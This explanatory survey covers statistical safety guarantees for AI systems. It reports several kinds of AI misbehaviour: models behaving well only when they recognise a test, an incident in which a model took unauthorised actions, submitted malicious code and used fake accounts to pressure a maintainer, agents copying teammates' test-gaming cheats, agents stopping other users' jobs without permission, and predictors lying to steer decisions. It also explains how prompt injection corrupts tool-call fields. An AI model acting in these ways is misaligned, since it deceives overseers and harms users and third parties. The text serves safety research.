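More recent research suggests that the problem is general. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that training on preferences can penalize a correct answer when it contradicts the user, and that larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions that connect biases in preference data to changes in a model's behavior. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one person's votes could change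 what a feedback-trained model told all users.

### Limiting how far a new model departs from a safe one

A developer can't be sure how users will change, but it can calculate how likely its old and new models are to give a given reply. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to decide how much of a new model's behavior to allow.

Suppose the old model speculates in 2 percent of its replies and the new one in 30 percent, and half of all speculative replies contain a false claim. The developer has 1,000 checked replies from the old model, of which 20 are speculative and 10 of those are false. The new model speculates 15 times as often, so each of the 10 false replies counts 15 times. The new model's estimated error rate is therefore 150 in 1,000, or 15 percent.

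If the developer will accept only 5 percent, it can cap each reply's probability at β times its probability under the old model, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

| Cap, β | Speculative replies | Replies with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 3.8 | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| 15 | 30% | 15% |

The algorithm starts with a low cap and raises it until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for one more reply with the worst possible outcome, would exceed the tolerance α. Prinster and colleagues proved that the average loss is then at most

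α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one of the checked cases changes. With α at 0.05, B at 1 and ε at 0.02, the limit is 0.069. The theorem uses exact weights that would take too long to compute, so the researchers approximated them in practice.

The test of the method used a very small language model, with 14 million parameters, that proposed sequences in a synthetic version of molecule design. Without a cap, more than 80 percent of the model's proposals soon broke the design rules. The method kept this share under control, and moderate limits led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The experiment included no users who could react.

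The method needs a starting model whose average loss is already within the tolerance. It also assumes that users keep asking the same kinds of questions, so it covers the changes a model makes to its own replies but not users' reactions to them. Performative risk control allows for such reactions, but only if the developer can limit their size.

The guarantee also limits only the average risk across all users. Suppose the old model would manipulate susceptible users in 0.1 percent of replies and the new one would do so in 99 percent. With a cap of 3.8, the rescaled model would still manipulate these users in about 28 percent of replies. If they are 2 percent of all users, this adds only about half a percentage point to the overall risk.

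### Separate limits for each part of an agent's action

Averages can also hide failures within a single action. To pay an invoice, an AI agent fills in a payment tool's fields for the account number, the amount and perhaps a message. Hidden text in an email could make the agent replace the account number with an attacker's. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safety limit should apply separately to each role a field can play, such as the target of an action, a credential or ordinary content.

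If a share p of all fields are targets, limiting corruption to a share α of all fields guarantees only that at most α / p of the targets are corrupted. Targets made up about 12 percent of fields in the tests by Rahman and colleagues, so an overall limit of 1 percent would allow about 8 percent of targets to be corrupted. On one benchmark with an overall limit of 10 percent, only 2.9 percent of all fields were corrupted, but these included every target that attackers tried to change.

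Their method gives each field a suspicion score, which is high if the field resembles untrusted text more than the user's own request. It then sets a threshold for each role, as a lender might for each group. Fields above the threshold go back to a trusted value, or the system blocks the call. For n past fields with a role, the method picks the highest threshold at which

(corrupted fields it would have let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

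With 500 past targets and a 1 percent limit, the threshold can let through at most four corrupted ones. With fewer than 99 past fields, no threshold can meet a 1 percent limit. Credentials appeared at most 22 times in any calibration set, so Rahman and colleagues had to pool them with targets and commands. The certificate then covers the pool but not credentials alone.

The evaluation used replays of recorded runs by agents based on six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 40 percent of runs without a defense and in none with the method. But the share of tasks completed fell from 35 percent to 25 percent when the method restored trusted values, and to 10 percent when it blocked suspicious calls. The method also changed or blocked 31 percent of legitimate fields.

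The guarantee requires future fields to resemble past ones within each role. When the researchers kept the thresholds fixed and changed the attacks or the language model, corrupted targets stayed within a 2 percent limit in all eight conditions. Simple fixed thresholds for each role worked equally well, so separating the roles mattered more than the statistical correction. When attackers stopped writing the exact account or address in readable text, the suspicion score became nearly useless. New thresholds based on these attacks kept corruption within the limit but changed or blocked 84 percent of legitimate fields.

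The limit also depends on how common attacks are, because it counts all fields, including those that nobody attacked. In these tests, attackers targeted at least 85 percent of the target fields. If they targeted only 1 percent, a 1 percent limit would hold even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues show that a developer can avoid this problem by calibrating only on attacked fields.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the values in the fields, not which tools the agent chooses or how often it uses them, so an agent that paid the right account twice would still comply.

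## AI systems that respond to tests and to one another

Applicants change their behavior when they learn what a decision rule rewards. A language model that recognizes a safety test could do the same, and then the certified system itself would be adapting. Similarly, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and US regulators took action in 2015.

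### Defeat devices

Regulators call such a component a defeat device. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to any AI system that meets three conditions:

1. Some property of the inputs differs between tests and real use.
2. The system behaves differently depending on that property, and nobody discloses this.
3. The system does better on the test's stated criterion in tests than in real use.

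A filter that openly refuses dangerous requests isn't a defeat device, because it conceals nothing. Ferrara also excludes ordinary distribution shift, but the three conditions don't. Suppose a model makes more mistakes on long prompts, and long prompts are rarer in tests than in real use. Unless someone has disclosed this, prompt length satisfies all three conditions, even though the model isn't detecting tests. An auditor could distinguish a defeat device from distribution shift by changing one suspected cue at a time and comparing the model's behavior, which is roughly what Ferrara proposes.

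A developer can install a defeat device deliberately, but one can also arise by accident. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers checked the replication rates of digital organisms during particular episodes, to prevent them from replicating quickly. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except in those episodes.

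### One model with two failure rates

Suppose a model acts unsafely 5 percent of the time when it treats a request as real, and never when it treats a request as a test. It judges which is which correctly 90 percent of the time. Its rates of unsafe behavior are then

in tests: 10% × 5% = 0.5%

in real use: 90% × 5% = 4.5%

A developer that allows a failure rate of at most 1 percent would typically see five failures in 1,000 tests and calculate an upper bound of about 0.9 percent, so the model would pass. With 100,000 tests, the bound would tighten to 0.54 percent, but the rate in real use would still be 4.5 percent. The safety test in HC-RLHF has the same weakness because it measures only the model's replies to test prompts.

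More generally, let a be the share of requests that the model judges correctly, and let u_real and u_test be its unsafe rates when it treats a request as real or as a test. Then

rate in use − rate in tests = (2a − 1) × (u_real − u_test)

In the example, this is 0.8 × 5 = 4 percentage points. The difference is zero if the model can only guess whether it is in a test, or if it behaves the same either way.

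A static guarantee assumes that test prompts are drawn at random from real use, in which case no model could distinguish them from real prompts better than by guessing. If a model correctly identifies 90 percent of test prompts and 90 percent of real ones, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.8. The general bound for shifted populations would then allow an unsafe rate of up to 80.5 percent in real use.

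### What more tests can achieve

Kovařík and colleagues argue that developers should design tests for models that may respond strategically. The argument applies to any model that behaves as if it were choosing the best strategy, even if it has no consciousness or desires.

In the main example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses if it writes no insecure code in the tests. A misaligned model gains 1 from each insecure program it writes after release. In the simplest version, it gains nothing from secure programs or from the tests. The third row of the table is based on the added assumption that 1 percent of real uses, but no tests, contain a clear sign that they are real.

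| The misaligned model | Chance of passing | Insecure programs after release |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time, regardless | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 10 |
| Recognizes 1% of real uses | 100% | 100 |
| Always knows which is which | 100% | 10,000 |

The first row shows the usual argument for testing. If the company initially thinks the model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, a pass reduces that chance to less than 1 in 20,000.

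In the second row, the model chooses the share p of insecure programs that maximizes (1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p, its chance of passing times its gain afterwards. The best p is 1/1,001. If the company ran 10,000 tests, the model would lower p and still pass 37 percent of the time, but it would write only about one insecure program after release. More tests limit the damage without catching the model more often. If a secure program were worth even a thousandth as much to the model as an insecure one, it would do best never to write insecure code.

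In the third row, the model does best by writing insecure code only when it recognizes real use, so it passes however many tests the company runs. The average damage is about 4 insecure programs in the second row and 100 in the third, including cases where the company catches the model. If the giveaways appear in tests instead, the model has a reason to misbehave whenever it sees none. The company can then catch it, and more tests can help.

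Some people expect developers to always be able to make tests realistic enough, or to detect scheming by inspecting a model's internal activity. Kovařík and colleagues reply that both are guesses about future methods, and that models could adapt to internal inspection too. Others object that testing will fail for far more capable systems, so improving it creates false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this inconclusive. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from such simple games, most of which assume that the company notices every insecure program.

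### How well models recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5.

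The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. If a model's ratings for tests and real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, the lowest and highest scores correspond to accuracies of roughly 69 and 81 percent. With 81 percent accuracy, the model in the earlier example would act unsafely in about 1 percent of tests and 4 percent of real uses.

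The scores show what models can do when asked directly, provided they answer honestly. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble a company's own traffic. Which model had written the replies in these conversations accounted for 11 percent of the variation in ratings, and every model tested found transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

Making tests look more natural may help less as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) analyzed the reasons six small models gave for judging whether a prompt was a test or real use. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters relied on formatting and artificial-looking details more than 90 percent of the time. This fell to about 60 percent for models with around 12 billion, and most of their other reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working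 out the question's purpose. Rewriting the prompts changed the models' verdicts from "test" to "real" in 48 percent of cases. Adjusting the models' internal activity as well raised this to about 70 percent.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

The evidence on whether models act on this ability is mixed. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but no harm resulted.

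UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The lower attack rate can't settle this, because either cause would produce it.

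A model can also excuse worse behavior by reasoning that it is in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. If a model acted unsafely only when it thought it was in a test, the earlier rates would be reversed, to 4.5 percent in tests and 0.5 percent in use. The tests would overstate the average risk, but the 0.5 percent would be cases where the model mistook real people for part of a test.

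But Mythos 5's stated reasons may not explain its behavior. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation.

At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation, according to an Anthropic document cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). In separate tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested had affected their behavior.

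*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out a similar gap in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, the model's internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But the report gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

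Other findings suggest that the effect is often small. Kaplan, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In the formula above, a can therefore be high while u_real and u_test are nearly equal.

But Knecht and colleagues' result doesn't cover every case, because models can recognize a test without saying so. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the internal signals linked to test awareness also changed safety-related behavior. The formula needs both u_real and u_test, but few published tests measure them separately.

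A test can also mislead when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked unaffected even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning turned off, the model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator that turns reasoning off to save money could therefore invalidate a certificate based on tests with reasoning on.

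### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model that behaves well in tests and alone may behave differently in a team, because other agents' work becomes part of its input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass that test and told them to report the problem instead. The 17 experiments, published in November 2026, involved 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how often agents running that model cheated in several of the experiments.

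| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission to cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Agents can also learn how to pass from cheats in the shared record, which may explain why some copied even rejected cheats. Cheating still spread even though the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats.

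The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbors. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Cheating did carry over within a single conversation, where 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't.

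All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results therefore show how cheating can spread, but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

### Why limits for single agents don't limit a group

Suppose a developer certifies that each agent cheats at most 7 percent of the time, based on tests of agents working alone. If 16 agents then start a task independently, the chance that at least one cheats is up to

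1 − 0.93¹⁶ = 69%

If the other agents see a first-round cheat marked as accepted, about 94 percent of them cheat in the second round. If nobody cheated in the first round, about 4 percent do. The first case has a probability of 0.69 and the second 0.31, so the average second-round rate is 0.69 × 94 + 0.31 × 4, or about 66 percent. The certificate was correct for agents working alone, but working together changed the distribution of their inputs.

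If each agent's chance of cheating stayed below a limit regardless of what the other agents did, the team's chance would also have a limit, but a higher one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat, which gives an upper bound on its cheating rate of about 3.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. For 16 agents, the chance that at least one cheats could be as high as 16 × 3.5 = 56 percent. To limit that chance to 5 percent, the developer would need a bound of about 0.3 percent per agent, which takes roughly 960 trials without any cheating. The trials would also have to represent everything that teammates might write.

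Adding up individual limits works when any one agent's mistake is enough to cause the harm. Other group outcomes depend on how the agents' choices combine. Suppose a group of nine agents succeeds if at least six choose resource A and at least two choose resource B. If two thirds of all agents choose A, every group could split six to three and succeed. But if two thirds of the groups unanimously choose A and the rest unanimously choose B, every group fails, even though the individual rates are the same.

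*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar result for groups of nine agents with the same requirement. Giving the agents in each group different random numbers hardly changed the total requests for A (158 of 216, compared with 160 without them). But it varied the choices within groups enough for nine of the 24 groups to complete all their jobs.

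Groups can also fail when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. Across 77 scenarios, users competed for a computing budget, places in a software release, clinic appointments, or a shared order or booking. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message one another.

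| Task and measure | Model | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of the best feasible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
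| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

The clinic figures are for cases where information about a patient arrived over several calls, which gives the coordinator an advantage because it hears every call. But in 57 percent of the cases that Opus 5's team missed, the agent responsible had all the facts about the patient's urgency and still didn't make the booking.

In the budget task, agents in larger teams often waited for someone else to act. As Sonnet 5's teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents tended to interfere instead, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. These runs usually had higher total value, so a guarantee on total value would reward agents for harming individual users.

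Paliskara and colleagues found a different remedy for each task. Adding a team leader helped with the budget task. In the clinic task, telling agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's team from 71 to 95 percent across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84 percent. The agents could therefore do the work, but testing their individual abilities wouldn't have predicted the team's performance.

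### Predictors that steer toward predictable outcomes

Even an AI system that only makes predictions can affect the world through people's reactions, as happens with self-fulfilling forecasts. If the system is scored on accuracy, it can score higher by steering people toward outcomes that are easier to predict. Training on past data alone doesn't directly reward this steering. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that it could still arise if a model searches for the predictions that will score best, or if developers keep the models that score highest after deployment.

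Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. For these patients, a prediction of exactly 70 percent has the lowest average squared error, 0.13, but the hospital then withholds the extra care and 90 percent of them die. If the prediction were just above 70 percent, they would get the care and most would survive, but the error would be 0.41.

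The hospital could instead ask for two predictions, one with extra care and one without. If the predictor honestly answers 20 and 90 percent, the hospital provides the care and the error is 0.16. But if the predictor falsely claims that 95 percent would die with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and tests only the accurate prediction of 90 percent, for an error of 0.09. The predictor can therefore reduce its error by lying about the option that the hospital won't try. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the hospital uses a single predictor and always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fully solve this problem.

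Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each one relative to the others:

score = own accuracy − average accuracy of the other predictors

The predictors' scores always add up to zero. For each option, the hospital considers only the most favorable prediction, and it picks the option that looks best. Suppose two predictors both claim that 95 percent of patients would die with extra care, so both score zero. If one switches to its honest estimate of 20 percent, the hospital provides the care. The honest predictor's error is then 0.16 and its rival's is about 0.72, so the honest predictor gains the difference, 0.56.

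If both predictors are honest, neither can gain by switching to a lie. If one exaggerates the risk of extra care, the decision stays the same because the hospital uses the other's more favorable prediction, and the predictor that lied loses 0.56. If one claims that only 5 percent of patients would die without the care, the decision changes, but 90 percent die and that predictor loses about 0.72. Steering the hospital toward a more predictable outcome doesn't improve either predictor's relative score, because it helps both equally.

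Hudson proved that honesty is an equilibrium under these rules, so no predictor can do better by changing its answers if the others keep theirs. In every equilibrium, the hospital picks the option it would choose if it knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee that choice, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident. Predictions about the options the hospital rejects can still be inaccurate, but the hospital can encourage honesty about them by sometimes choosing at random among options it finds acceptable.

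The proof assumes that the predictors aim only to maximize their scores, reach an equilibrium and all have the true probabilities. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. A predictor with better information than its rival about one option can expect to outscore it if the hospital picks that option, so it has an incentive to steer the hospital there. The options must also be specific. If "extra care" covers several treatments, a prediction could still influence which one the doctors use. Hudson shows that a long list of options can be manageable, since repeatedly comparing one half with the other finds the best of 1,000 in about ten rounds.

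In a small artificial environment with eight actions, ordinary training made a model accurate about the action people took but less accurate overall, because its predictions influenced their choice. Zero-sum training, in which two predictions compete, improved accuracy across all actions and led to better decisions. It also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster when the two predictions differed slightly. This suggests that small differences in knowledge may not make the method fail. But both predictions came from the same model, so the experiments didn't test competing predictors with very different information.
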